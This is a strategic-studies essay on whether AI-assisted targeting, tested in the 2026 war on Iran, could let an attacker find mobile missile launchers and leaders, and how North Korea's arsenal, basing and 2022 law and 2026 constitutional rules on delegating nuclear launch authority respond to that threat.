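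The hunt for Iraq's Scud launchers seems to have reduced the rate of fire, since crews who spend most of their time hiding fire less often. Iraq fired nearly five missiles a day in the first week and about one and a half a day after that, 88 in all. But the launches continued into the last week of the war, and on 25 February a single Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia.

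AI ought to reduce the problems of slow recognition and slow response. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) predicted rapid progress in tracking launchers because the technology would come from commercial firms. He imagined drones, satellites, hacked computers, phone tracking and informers repeatedly detecting the same target, with AI directing the search and passing locations to fast weapons. He did not expect any one sensor to be decisive. He also thought even limited success would change what governments believed was possible. The 2026 attacks on Iran have been the largest public test so far of his prediction about tracking launchers.

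### Choosing targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the first phase of the war lasted until a ceasefire in early April. American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other information about enemy positions. Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Citing the Washington Post and the Guardian, The Decoder reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. It also recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for each strike.

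This made targeting much faster. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the first day's total at more than 1,000 targets, ten times what was possible before Maven. The pace later settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The White House said American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, including over 2,000 for command and control, 1,500 for air defence and 1,450 for industry. The Pentagon's briefing also listed 450 ballistic missile storage facilities, according to the Washington Free Beacon.

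Nearly everything in those categories stays in one place or moves rarely. A planner who already has thousands of possible targets can use AI to sort them, match them to weapons and check them against recent images. AI can do all of this well without finding a single hidden launcher. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that efforts to bring AI into American targeting began nearly a decade ago, so the war tested a fairly mature system.

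One building hit on the first day was a school that had once been part of a military complex. Critics blamed such errors on too much reliance on AI, though the public evidence doesn't show what part the software played. Whatever the cause, a building's change of use is much easier to track than a launcher that moved twenty minutes ago.

### What happened to Iran's launchers

American officials described the campaign against Iran's missiles as a success from the start. In early March, the White House said in *America's Warriors Are Obliterating Iranian Terror Regime with Unrelenting Force* (2026) that ballistic missile launches had fallen 86% since the first day. At a briefing on 8 April, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth called the launchers, factories and stockpiles "depleted and decimated and almost completely ineffective", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *As 2-week ceasefire takes hold, Pentagon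 touts 'decisive military victory'* (2026). The tallies reported from that briefing did not include the number of mobile launchers destroyed.

American intelligence estimates, which anonymous officials gave to the press, were much less favourable. The Council on Foreign Relations noted a CNN report on them in early April. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and Al Arabiya's *US intelligence says Iran retains major missile capabilities* (2026), which cited the New York Times, gave fuller figures. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) reported a later estimate from the Wall Street Journal.

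| Reported in 2026 | Who gave the figure | Launchers left | Missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | Sources quoted by CNN | About half | – |
| May | US official | About 75% | About 70% |
| May | Officials quoted by the New York Times | About 70% | About 70% |
| May | President Trump | – | 18–19% |
| November | Officials quoted by the Wall Street Journal | – | 1,500 to 2,500 (low confidence) |

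*Percentages are shares of Iran's pre-war force.*

The estimate of surviving launchers rose between April and May, probably because some had been trapped underground rather than destroyed. American and Israeli aircraft had bombed the entrances to underground missile bases and the bulldozers Iran sent to clear them. The official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that by May Iran had reopened almost all its underground storage and finished assembling some new missiles. Iran had also regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. Above ground, crews moved after firing, which made the launchers hard to track, according to two of CNN's sources.

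Trapping a launcher is still useful to an attacker. If the crew needs two days to dig it out, the launcher can't fire during that time, and the attacker can bomb the tunnel again or look for other launchers. In a disarming strike, however, the attacker would have to know where every exit was and keep them all closed until it had destroyed what was inside or the other government had given in.

If about 70% of the launchers survived, the campaign destroyed about 30% in 38 days. At that rate, a force of 20 would have 14 left. Even if the campaign destroyed half, the chance of destroying all 20 would be about one in a million, assuming, as before, that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. But the attackers in Iran faced a harder task, with thousands of other targets to hit and many more than 20 launchers to find. An attacker concerned only with 20 launchers could give each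 one far more attention. A thousand strikes on the first day would allow 50 per launcher, so the difficulty would be knowing where to aim them.

The 86% drop in Iran's launches is poor evidence that its launchers were destroyed. Iraq's launch rate fell by about two-thirds in 1991, even though no air strike was confirmed to have destroyed a launcher. Launches can also fall because crews are hiding, their tunnels are blocked, or the government is saving missiles. Iran still had many missiles to fire. American and Gulf forces intercepted 1,700 ballistic missiles before the April ceasefire, by the Pentagon's count. A further agreement in June soon broke down, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026). *The US says it thwarted an Iranian missile attack* (Finley, 2026) reports that Iran fired several ballistic missiles at American forces on 28 July, five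 months into the war. Both sides fired barrages two days later, according to the Associated Press's *U.S. and Iran trade missile barrages* (2026). Iranian missiles and drones were still hitting ships in late November.

In both wars, the attackers claimed much more than later evidence supported. Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* reported that new intelligence suggested Trump and his advisers had overestimated the damage they could do to missile sites and underestimated Iran's ability to recover. The administration denounced the reporting as propaganda for Iran. Trump's figure for surviving missiles was about a quarter of the one his intelligence officials gave newspapers the same week.

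That gap should worry a small nuclear state, because a leader who wrongly believes an attack can succeed might order it. Clary thinks leaders in a crisis would never be sure enough to try, but a leader who thinks the enemy has 18% of its missiles left when his analysts estimate 70% may be easier to convince. Even if North Korea's government concluded that the United States is bad at hunting launchers, it could still fear an American president who believes otherwise.

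### The killing of Khamenei

The attack on Iran's leaders was much more successful. Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, died on the first morning in an Israeli strike on the main government complex in Tehran, which contained his home and offices. *Thought they'd never be caught* (Williams, 2026) reports that the strike relied on American intelligence. Two senior military figures, Ali Shamkhani and Mohammad Pakpour, also died that day. Other missiles and bombs hit two more gatherings of officials within about half a minute.

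Planners had always intended to kill the top leaders in the opening barrage, but changed the timing at the last minute when Israel learned that a meeting had moved, according to a March report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The attackers had worked to make Iran think no strike was close, so its leaders kept meeting in person. The Irish Times' *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader* (2026) quotes a defence official who said that Israel achieved "tactical surprise" even though Iran was preparing for war. Khamenei had plenty of warning, since Trump had said publicly in June 2025 that the United States knew where he was hiding and could have killed him.

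People briefed on the operation attributed its success to good intelligence and months of preparation. Maven may have helped to organise the wider attack, but the public accounts don't credit AI with finding Khamenei. He was also an easier target than a launcher, because only one man held his office, he had a known address, and his advisers had to meet him. An attacker looking for launchers has to find dozens of similar trucks whose crews can park almost anywhere.

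Iran kept fighting after Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei was killed. It fired missiles and drones within hours, partly because it had spread command among units that could carry on without Tehran. An interim council took over the next day, and Khamenei's son Mojtaba later became supreme leader. *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* (Bennett, 2026) treats this as a warning to Washington. The United States struck about 1,000 targets on the first day, Israel flew 700 fighter sorties, and both had unprecedented intelligence on where Iran's leaders were. They killed many senior figures, but the structure of government survived. Bennett doubts that American intelligence on North Korea's leaders will ever be as good, and notes that a 2022 North Korean law provides for automatic nuclear launch if the command system is in danger.

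Bennett argues that Iran's case makes it harder to believe the US and South Korean promise to end the Kim regime if North Korea attacks the South with nuclear weapons. That threat differs from a disarming strike, which could succeed without ending a regime if it delayed the launch order until the missiles were destroyed. Iran's government, however, got its launch orders out in time, at least for conventional missiles.

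Its success may not carry over to nuclear forces. A government can let many local commanders fire ordinary missiles because one launched by mistake does limited damage. Most governments keep much tighter control of nuclear weapons. If Iran had had nuclear weapons and only Khamenei could order their use, his death could have left crews waiting until someone else had the authority to order a launch. The Philadelphia Inquirer's account also suggests that such a leader is hard to replace under attack. A month after the strike, Mojtaba Khamenei appeared to be largely isolated for his own protection, and a senior Israeli security official said that he made decisions "from time to time". Hiding may keep a successor alive, but it also makes it hard for him to give orders quickly.

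Khamenei's death also supports a more alarming conclusion than Bennett's, that a strong state can now find and kill a well-guarded leader in the first minutes of a war. Al-Monitor quotes a speaker at a Palantir event who argued that cutting the time needed to find and strike a target from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Iran was still firing months later, so the claim was wrong about the country as a whole. But a ruler is likely to take more notice of Khamenei's death than of Iran's continued firing. The war gave small nuclear states more reason to fear for their leaders than for their launchers, and so a reason to consider predelegation.

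### A nuclear-armed target

Time is the largest difference between these campaigns and a disarming strike. The coalition had 43 days in Iraq, and the United States and Israel had 38 in Iran before the first ceasefire, so they could bomb a site, check the damage and bomb it again. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear-armed state would have to destroy nearly all of its nuclear forces before the first crew fired, perhaps within minutes. Iran fired back on the first day. Preventing that was not the attackers' overriding aim, but a disarming strike with the same result would have failed that day.

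The attackers destroyed about 80% of Iran's air defence systems, by the Pentagon's estimate, and then watched the country with drones and aircraft for weeks. An attacker planning a disarming strike can't spend weeks doing this first, because the bombing would prompt the victim to move its weapons or use them. It would have to rely mainly on satellites, stealthy aircraft, spies and whatever it had learned in peacetime. But an attacker willing to use nuclear weapons could destroy launchers whose position it knew only roughly, which neither the 1991 nor the 2026 campaign attempted.

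Geography helps some small states less than it helped Iran, which has an area of about 1.65 million square kilometres, roughly fourteen times that of North Korea. By Clary's method, covering Iran would take about 150 aircraft in the air, compared with eleven for North Korea. Mountains and tunnels also helped Iran, and North Korea has plenty of both. Iraq's crews managed to hide even in fairly open desert.

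In both wars, the missiles that got through also did little enough damage for the attackers to go on fighting. If missile defences stopped 95% of the missiles they engaged, 1,700 interceptors would imply about 90 failures. The United States and its partners could withstand that many conventional warheads, but a single nuclear one could destroy much of a city. A country with a small arsenal might have only a few missiles left to fire, and the evidence on stopping so few is more favourable to the attacker. The American military said that it intercepted every missile in the attack of 28 July. But defending against repeated attacks used up many interceptors, and a Pentagon assessment cited by the Congressional Research Service found that the war had depleted important stocks of munitions.

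How other governments interpret the war may matter more than these comparisons. Bracken wrote in 2020 that Pakistan and North Korea had been slow to see that better tracking endangered their mobile missiles. They have now watched most of Iran's launchers survive and its leader die on the first morning. The Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* predicts that Kim Jong Un will conclude that Iran's real mistake was failing to build nuclear weapons, and suggests that he may become more willing to use his own.

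## North Korea: warheads, launchers and what its enemies can see

Kim called for an "exponential increase" in his nuclear arsenal in December 2022, three years before the attack on Iran. Outsiders agree that the arsenal has grown since then but disagree on its size. Kristensen and Korda estimate that North Korea had assembled about 60 warheads by January 2026 and had enough plutonium and highly enriched uranium for at least 90. SIPRI's estimate was 50 a year earlier and 30 in 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han 2026) gives a range of 60 to 100 weapons for July 2026. In August, President Trump put the number at 57. The next day, South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told parliament that the usual estimate was 80 to 120, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026).

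This uncertainty protects Kim. An attacker that destroyed 60 warheads could not tell whether it had destroyed the whole stockpile or half of it.

Most of the missiles travel by road. In 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?*, Vann Van Diepen, a former American official who worked on weapons proliferation, gives these rough numbers:

| Type of missile | Number | Targets in range |
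|---|---|---|
| Short- and medium-range ballistic | Several hundred missiles, over 200 launchers | South Korea, Japan |
| Intermediate-range ballistic | Probably about 10 missiles | Guam |
| Intercontinental ballistic | At least 10 missiles | Continental United States |
| Land-attack cruise | Unknown | South Korea, Japan |

*Estimates for mid-2026. Most of the short- and medium-range missiles carry conventional warheads.*

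### Ten missiles for America, hundreds for its neighbours

Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are North Korea's only means of hitting the continental United States, and the country may have little more than ten. They are its largest missiles, so their launchers are hard to hide or replace. Open Nuclear Network's *The First DPRK Missile Launch from a Railmobile Launcher* noted in 2021 that North Korea was reportedly short of heavy trucks, and that its home-built tracked vehicles could not carry large missiles. North Korea has since prepared to build many more launchers, according to 38 North.

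The long-range missiles may have another weakness. NK News' *Why guidance systems are the Achilles’ heel of North Korea’s missile arsenal* uses a study of launch sites to argue that the missiles' guidance systems leave them vulnerable to pre-emptive strikes. If their crews must fire from prepared positions, an attacker could watch those positions instead of the whole country. Kristensen and Korda also find no public evidence that North Korea has an operational nuclear warhead for an ICBM.

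Suppose an American president wanted only to protect American cities, and had a 95% chance of destroying each of ten launchers. By the formula in the first section, the chance of destroying all ten would be about 60%. If missile defences stopped three-quarters of the missiles that survived, the chance that none reached the United States would rise to 88%.

Protecting Seoul and Tokyo is much harder. If the ICBMs and intermediate-range missiles take 20 of the 60 warheads, about 40 remain for more than 200 shorter-range launchers. The attacker can't tell which launchers have them, so it has to find and hit every launcher. Even if it still had a 95% chance of destroying each one, it would have only about a 13% chance of destroying all 40 nuclear-armed ones. The crew of a surviving conventional launcher could also collect a nuclear missile from storage, if any remained.

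Kim therefore has the most reason to fear for his ICBMs. Han describes their purpose as "decoupling", which here means making an American president hesitate to defend South Korea for fear of losing an American city. A believable claim that AI could track ten very large launchers would threaten that purpose, even if Kim were sure that most of his other missiles would survive.

### What the United States and South Korea can see

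North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometres. Most of its roads are unpaved, so the heaviest launchers have few places to go, and software has little civilian traffic to confuse with them. Permanent missile facilities are hard to hide even from the public. In 2018, researchers used commercial satellite images to identify an undisclosed base at Sakkanmol with deep tunnels for missiles, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Commercial Satellites Reveal North Korean Missile Base* (2018).

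Finding a building is easier than knowing what is in it. RFA's *North Korean buildings near DMZ could be rocket infrastructure, experts say* (2026) describes new construction near the border with South Korea. The imagery analyst Joseph Bermudez thought the buildings were probably for rocket launchers, because each had an access road designed for military vehicles, but the images didn't show any launchers. An attacker could list every building as a target and still not know which were empty.

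Bowers and Hiim found in *International Security* in 2021 that South Korea could not watch all of North Korea continuously, which left gaps in which a crew could prepare and fire a missile unseen. To close these gaps, South Korea had bought four American Global Hawk surveillance drones and planned to launch four radar satellites between 2023 and 2025, followed by a constellation of small, cheap ones. In the meantime it relied heavily on American surveillance. American officials had insisted on keeping control of that surveillance, partly because they feared that South Korea might draw the United States into a war.

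North Korea could do little to stop an attack once it began. Its aircraft are old, and Bowers and Hiim expected that South Korea's F-35 stealth fighters could circle over the country undetected. It has no early-warning satellites, and a ballistic missile fired from 500 kilometres away lands in about six minutes. *North Korea’s Strategic Situational Awareness Capabilities* (Arterburn, 2020) lists some ways it could interfere, including GPS jamming, false radio messages and cyberattacks. But its best protection is to move the launchers out of their bases before a war starts. 38 North calls them highly survivable once dispersed, which means they are much less safe on an ordinary day, when they are still in their bases.

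### South Korea's Kill Chain

South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but since 2012 it has openly planned to destroy North Korea's missiles before their crews can fire them. It calls the system of sensors, missiles and aircraft that would do this Kill Chain, and a missile defence system would try to stop any that survived. In 2016, after North Korea's fifth nuclear test, South Korea added a plan called Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, under which it would respond to an attack by striking North Korea's leaders and military headquarters with conventional weapons.

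A later government gave both plans a blander joint name but raised planned spending on these forces from about $7 billion for 2016–20 to $28 billion for 2020–24. In December 2019 the air force released a promotional video in which an F-35 flies over North Korea and bombs a missile that is about to launch.

Bowers and Hiim see all this as insurance in case the United States abandons South Korea. They therefore assumed that South Korea would fight alone, and they doubted that it could disarm North Korea, partly because it might have too little time. The original plan allowed thirty minutes from detecting launch preparations to destroying the launcher, but in 2018 an American general, Paul Selva, said that North Korea could launch in about twelve. A cruise missile flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour travels only 200 kilometres in twelve minutes.

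A ballistic missile that took six minutes to arrive would leave another six for sensors to detect the launcher, officers to check the sighting and someone to order the strike. AI could speed up the first two steps. The person giving the order would then have to trust the software's identification or risk losing the chance to hit the launcher.

South Korea may also have had too few weapons to hit everything at once. Bowers and Hiim calculated that its F-15 fighters could deliver 86 long-range cruise missiles in a first strike, and its army had 60 launchers for surface-to-surface missiles. South Korean lawmakers had suggested that North Korea might have 200 launchers and more than 1,000 missiles. A South Korean news report said the planned missile force could destroy 70% of North Korea's long-range artillery and missiles within a day. If that also applied to the 200 launchers, 60 would be left,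 so the plan was far from a disarming strike. These figures date from around 2020 or earlier, and both countries have built more missiles since.

As Bowers and Hiim point out, a plan that would probably fail can still deter Kim, because he can't be certain that it would fail. Minimum deterrence relies on the same reasoning, except that the attacker is the one who can't be certain. But Kim's fear of a strike could also make a crisis more dangerous. Kill Chain calls for a strike when a North Korean attack looks imminent, so Kim could provoke a strike by dispersing his launchers, even if he only meant to protect them. If he leaves them where they are, a strike is more likely to succeed.

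The threat that the United States would destroy his regime in return might not stop Kim from firing first. Bowers and Hiim argue that he might do so in desperation if he were convinced that a strike to disarm him and end his rule was about to begin. He could fire shorter-range nuclear missiles at the South Korean forces preparing to attack, and hold back the ICBMs to discourage American retaliation. His forces have rehearsed part of this. Han reports realistic exercises that simulate nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts.

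South Korea would also struggle to convince Kim that it wanted to destroy only his nuclear weapons. His nuclear and conventional missiles share launchers, so an attack on them would cripple much of his army too. A public plan to kill him gives him little reason to expect restraint, and he might not dare to negotiate if a telephone call could reveal where he was. Panda (2023), in *Indo-Pacific Missile Arsenals*, thinks nuclear use in the region is most likely to begin with a conventional war in which a government mistakes strikes on missiles or leaders for an attempt to disarm it. The threat to Kim's life also gives him a reason to let others fire if he is dead or out of contact.

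### How North Korea makes the search harder

Bowers and Hiim also object that North Korea can find ways around Kill Chain more cheaply than South Korea can improve it. An attacker has to recognise a launcher, keep track of it, hit it before it fires, and know that there are no others. North Korea's ways of basing its missiles make different parts of this task harder, and some are much more effective than others.

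Solid fuel gives an attacker less time to find and destroy a missile before launch. Liquid-fuelled missiles generally need fuelling before use, and Panda explains that fuelling them in the field takes extra vehicles and gives sensors more to detect. Solid fuel is loaded at the factory, so the launcher can stay hidden until shortly before it fires. North Korea has unveiled three solid-fuelled ICBMs since 2023, but many of its older missiles still use liquid fuel. Kristensen and Korda give only two launcher totals, about 50 for Scuds and more than 100 for a medium-range missile, and both are for liquid-fuelled types.

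Tunnels make launchers hard to track. A satellite may photograph one driving in, but the image won't show when it will come out, or which exit it will use if there are several. Bowers and Hiim mention thousands of hardened underground shelters across the country, some of them for leaders and other forces. Iran's experience suggests that bombing the entrances might delay the launchers inside without destroying them.

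Missiles are harder to recognise when they are carried by train. In September 2021 a new "railway-borne missile regiment" fired two short-range missiles from a railway car in the mountains of Yangdok County. Open Nuclear Network observed that crews could attach such a car to an ordinary cargo train. It counted about 35 tunnels along the line in that county, the longest 2.8 kilometres. But trains can travel only on track, which greatly reduces the area to search. American intelligence also used to locate Soviet missile trains by their radio signals. Software that could reliably pick out a missile car among freight cars would remove most of the advantage of putting missiles on trains.

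North Korea also fired a short-range missile in 2022, probably from a lake bed, and another from a silo in 2023. Water hides a launcher from cameras and radar and forces an attacker to look beyond the roads. A silo never moves, so an attacker has to find it only once, and modern missiles are accurate enough to destroy it. It might still be useful as one more place that could hold a missile, ready to fire without being driven anywhere first. 38 North treats the rail, lake and silo launches as experiments and expects North Korea to keep relying mainly on road vehicles.

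Submarines would force an attacker to search the sea as well, with different sensors, but North Korea has been slow to build them. A converted submarine with room for ten missiles left its construction hall in 2023 but had not begun sea trials by mid-2026, and a nuclear-powered one is still under construction. 38 North judges the existing boats far too noisy to escape American and South Korean anti-submarine forces in wartime. They would be safest near the coast, where other North Korean forces could protect them, but their missiles could not reach Guam or the United States from there. A navy also usually needs three submarines to keep one on patrol, so truck-mounted launchers are much cheaper to add.

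North Korea needs dummy launchers less than most states do, because its conventional launchers already act as decoys. In June 2026 it announced a plan to raise its capacity to make ballistic and cruise missiles by 2.5 times over five years. Van Diepen (2026), in *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles*, expects most of the new missiles to carry conventional warheads. If North Korea also builds more launchers for them, an attacker will have to treat each launcher as possibly nuclear.

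Building more warheads leaves an attacker with more to destroy and less confidence that it has found them all, even though each warhead is no harder to find. On 3 June Kim visited a new uranium enrichment plant, probably at the Yongbyon nuclear site, and said that production capacity had more than doubled between 2021 and 2025. Van Diepen cites estimates that the plant has about 4,600 centrifuges and could produce enough uranium for at least four to eight weapons a year. Kim might want many of the new warheads for ICBMs, because an attacker would destroy some missiles before launch, others would fail, and American defences would stop a few more.

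Han estimates that North Korea can produce enough material in total for 7 to 18 weapons a year. At that rate, starting from 60 warheads in mid-2026, it would have about 120 to 220 by mid-2035. The higher figure is close to Britain's stockpile today, so North Korea's arsenal would still be small by the standard used here, but it would be much harder to destroy completely, particularly if the number of ICBMs also grew.

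### Whether fear of AI explains the build-up

Most of these efforts are older than the current claims about AI. North Korea put its first nuclear force on road vehicles in the 1990s, when it already had a large force of road-mobile conventional missiles. It has worked on submarine missiles since at least 2012 and tested a solid-fuelled one in 2016. Kim's call for an exponential increase came only a month after ChatGPT's release. American air power, South Korea's Kill Chain and allied missile defences are enough to explain the build-up. In its official account of the 2021 rail launch, North Korea praised the system as an "efficient counter-strike means" and did not mention AI.

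Nevertheless, published reports have given North Korea reason to worry about AI since at least 2018. Reuters' *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program to Find Hidden* (July 2018) described classified American research on using AI to anticipate missile launches and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. The Oman Observer's version of the story, *A secret AI to help find hidden N-missiles*, mentioned a pilot project focused on North Korea and quoted Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, saying that AI lets you "find the needle in the haystack". Work was speaking about AI in general, and the story gave no evidence that the project had found any launchers.

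Kim's recent public comments on military AI have called for more of it. The News International's *North Korea tests AI-powered strategic missile as Seoul-Pyongyang DMZ tensions escalate* (2026) covered the 3 October test of an "AI-linked" intermediate-range missile. Two weeks later, North Korea said it had tested a torpedo that used AI to detect targets and steer, according to ABC News' *North Korea says it tested new torpedo system with AI capabilities* (2026). At the end of the month, Kim called for "absolute superiority" in drones and wider military use of AI, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026).

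His government does complain about its enemies' weapons. In June it condemned an American sale of air-to-air missiles to South Korea as "war exports", according to the North Korea Times article *North Korea slams US 'war exports'*. If it has ever publicly named American or South Korean AI as a threat to its launchers, the statement has attracted little notice.

A government worried about AI might prefer not to admit it, so the lack of complaints doesn't show that Kim is unconcerned. His building programme is also inconclusive, because tunnels, solid fuel and extra launchers protect against human analysts and stealth aircraft as well as AI. Van Diepen expects North Korea to do more to protect its launchers after the Iran war, but those measures would look much the same whether or not Kim had AI in mind. Better evidence would be measures that make sense mainly against software, such as changing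 the shape of launchers so that a program trained on old images no longer recognises them.

North Korea may also display warheads for reasons that have little to do with fear of a disarming strike. In late November 2026, Kim made his most significant inspection of warheads since 2023. *What Kim Jong Un’s latest nuclear tour signals about his stance* (Panda, 2026) suggests that he may have been showing the United States what sort of arms control talks he would accept.

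## North Korea: firing orders if the leadership is attacked

Tunnels, trains and extra launchers can protect Kim's missiles, but launch crews still need an order to fire them. South Korea's retaliation plan targets Kim himself, and he has seen how quickly Khamenei died. He therefore has to decide who may order a launch if he is dead or out of contact, and how much of that authority to delegate in advance.

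### Always and never

*Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver's book on civilian control of American nuclear weapons, explains why the always/never dilemma is hard to escape. Safeguards against unauthorized launch make it harder to guarantee an authorized one, and the reverse is also true. If a launch needs the consent of two officials, a rogue officer can't start a war alone, but an attacker can block the launch by killing either official. If a crew may fire once it loses contact with the capital, killing the leader no longer prevents retaliation, but a broken radio could cause a nuclear attack.

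Feaver called a command system assertive if political leaders control both the decision and the weapons, and delegative if they leave both to officers. In their chapter for Narang and Sagan, Arceneaux and Feaver point out that soldiers always fire the weapons in the end, so they classify systems by when soldiers gain the ability to do so. Under delegative control, soldiers have it in peacetime, as British submarine crews do, guided by sealed letters from the prime minister. Under assertive control, they get it only late in a crisis. Conditional control falls between the two, with leaders keeping tight control of the weapons in peacetime and handing them over early in a crisis.

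Arceneaux and Feaver think North Korea probably uses conditional control, though the evidence is thin. A military committee of the ruling party appears to hold the warheads in peacetime. Once Kim releases them, missile units collect them and fit them to missiles. There is no sign that the warheads have permissive action links, locks that stop a weapon from working until someone enters a code. Dispersing the warheads may therefore give missile crews the ability to fire them even if Kim has not given permission, either through predelegation or by a direct order.

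Conditional control spares a ruler from having to trust his officers with nuclear weapons every day, but it means handing them control at a dangerous moment. The handover alarms the enemy. It also gives officers influence over nuclear operations when politicians may be trying to reduce tensions and everyone has poor information.

States that fear for their nuclear weapons have not always loosened control over them. Arceneaux and Feaver compared eight regional nuclear powers and found that nuclear threats were a poor predictor of how each ran its command. China and India kept tight central control although their arsenals may have been vulnerable. Conventional threats mattered more: Pakistan, North Korea and Cold War France all faced stronger conventional forces and adopted delegative or conditional control. Eight cases are limited evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that a claim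 about AI tracking would by itself make Kim predelegate. The two kinds of threat are hard to separate in Korea, however, because South Korea would use conventional weapons to attack both Kim's missiles and his regime.

The danger of predelegation also depends on how many people receive the permission. Suppose each commander has a 50% chance of surviving the opening attack with working links to some missile crews, and a 0.5% chance of wrongly ordering a launch during the crisis. For m commanders acting independently, the chance that at least one can retaliate is

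$$1-0.5^m$$

and the chance of at least one wrongful order is

$$1-0.995^m$$

| Commanders with permission | Chance that at least one can retaliate | Chance of a wrongful launch order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 88% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 2.5% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

*Illustrative figures.*

The first five commanders provide almost all the benefit, but each one added increases the danger. A ruler can therefore have reliable retaliation without trusting every launcher crew, as long as his few chosen commanders are far apart and use separate communications. If all the commanders shared a relay station and it were lost, only permission given directly to the crews would still work. So a government that feared for its communications would have the strongest reason to give crews that permission, which is the most dangerous option.

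### What the 2022 law orders

In September 2022 North Korea replaced its 2013 nuclear law with one that gives Kim "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. The new law also orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack by hostile forces endangers the nuclear command system. The strike is to follow a plan made in advance, and its targets include "the starting point of provocation and the command", in the wording reprinted by We Are The Mighty. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, reads the clause as a warning that killing North Korea's leaders would not remove its nuclear options.

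The condition for firing is met if an attack, nuclear or not, puts the command system in danger, even if Kim is still alive. This is looser than most accounts suggest. The clause also doesn't specify who judges whether the condition has been met.

The word "automatically" could mean that people, rather than a computer, fire the missiles. The law also creates a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to help him make decisions and carry them out. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) takes this as evidence that people would stay involved. It suggests that Kim would prepare an order in advance, and crews would carry it out against assigned targets if he were killed or incapacitated. The article finds nothing in the law that passes launch authority to a successor. But Ankit Panda, quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through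 in new N Korea nuclear*, thought the wording might mean that a senior official would authorise strikes if Kim died. The text is too vague to rule out either reading.

The automatic strike is a fallback, because other clauses of the law would let Kim use nuclear weapons first, long before anyone had attacked his command system. He may do so if he judges that a fatal attack on important targets is near, or to take the initiative in a war. In APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, the South Korean scholar Jun Bong-geun counts five such cases, which are broad enough to cover a domestic crisis. He also notes that the law requires nuclear forces to be ready to launch in any circumstances.

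### What Article 89 permits

In May 2026 South Korea's government released the text of a revised constitution that North Korea's parliament had approved in March. Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim. He "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation, according to the translation printed in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026).

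The sources differ on whether delegation is optional and on who would receive the authority. The institute's commentary uses "should delegate", which would make the article close to an instruction, but its translation has "may", and 38 North's *Quick Take* also treats delegation as an option. *North Korea's amended constitution redefines borders and rejects reunification* (Kim, Park and Reddy, 2026) describes the recipient as another official, whereas the institute and 38 North name an organisation.

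Many news reports ran the law and the constitution together. Statement's *North Korea Plans Nuclear Retaliation if Kim Is Killed* (2026) presented "automatically and immediately", the phrase from 2022, as part of the new provision. Bulin, in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, announced an automatic strike in the headline but described delegation in the article. The two texts do different things:

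| | 2022 law | Article 89 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | An attack endangers the nuclear command system | None stated |
| Effect | Orders a strike under an existing plan | Lets Kim pass on authority to use nuclear weapons |
| Who would act | Not clear | The state nuclear command organisation |

If Kim died after delegating under Article 89, a group of officials would have to decide what to do, and they might decide not to fire.

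The Institute for the Study of War regards the article as a new move towards delegation, and says North Korea had never mentioned delegating nuclear command. It suggests that Kim may have concluded that a single strike could prevent retaliation if he alone could order it, and that he may worry about scattered launchers losing contact with headquarters. 38 North thinks it highly probable that nothing has changed. In its view, plans to pass on authority have probably existed for years, and North Korea is publicising them to warn its enemies. It says the 2022 law already contained such a plan, although its earlier article found no transfer of authority to a successor in that law.

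The published texts can't show whether the plan is new, because Kim might publish the same sentence even if he had adopted the plan years earlier. Even if it is new, the plan is modest. Article 89 would pass authority to a central body, rather than to missile crews in the mountains, and Kim appoints that body, which answers to his own commission. An attacker could add its headquarters to the target list. A crew that had lost contact with Kim might well have lost contact with the body too, and the institute itself calls the option to delegate necessary but insufficient for commanding dispersed forces.

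The Week's *'Terrified' Kim Jong-un ensures nuclear launch if he is killed by enemy* (2026) links the change to the war in Iran. The timing makes this possible, since Khamenei died on 28 February. But 38 North thinks the document probably combines amendments from several sessions of parliament going back to 2021, so Article 89 could be older than the war.

### Kim's reasons to keep control himself

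To make a deputy's nuclear authority work, Kim would have to name him in advance, teach him how the nuclear forces operate, give him a separate command centre and tell the chain of command when to obey him. The deputy would then also be well placed to remove Kim. 38 North's 2022 article adds that a successor might not retaliate after Kim's death, hoping to save his own life. An enemy who expected this would be less afraid to kill Kim.

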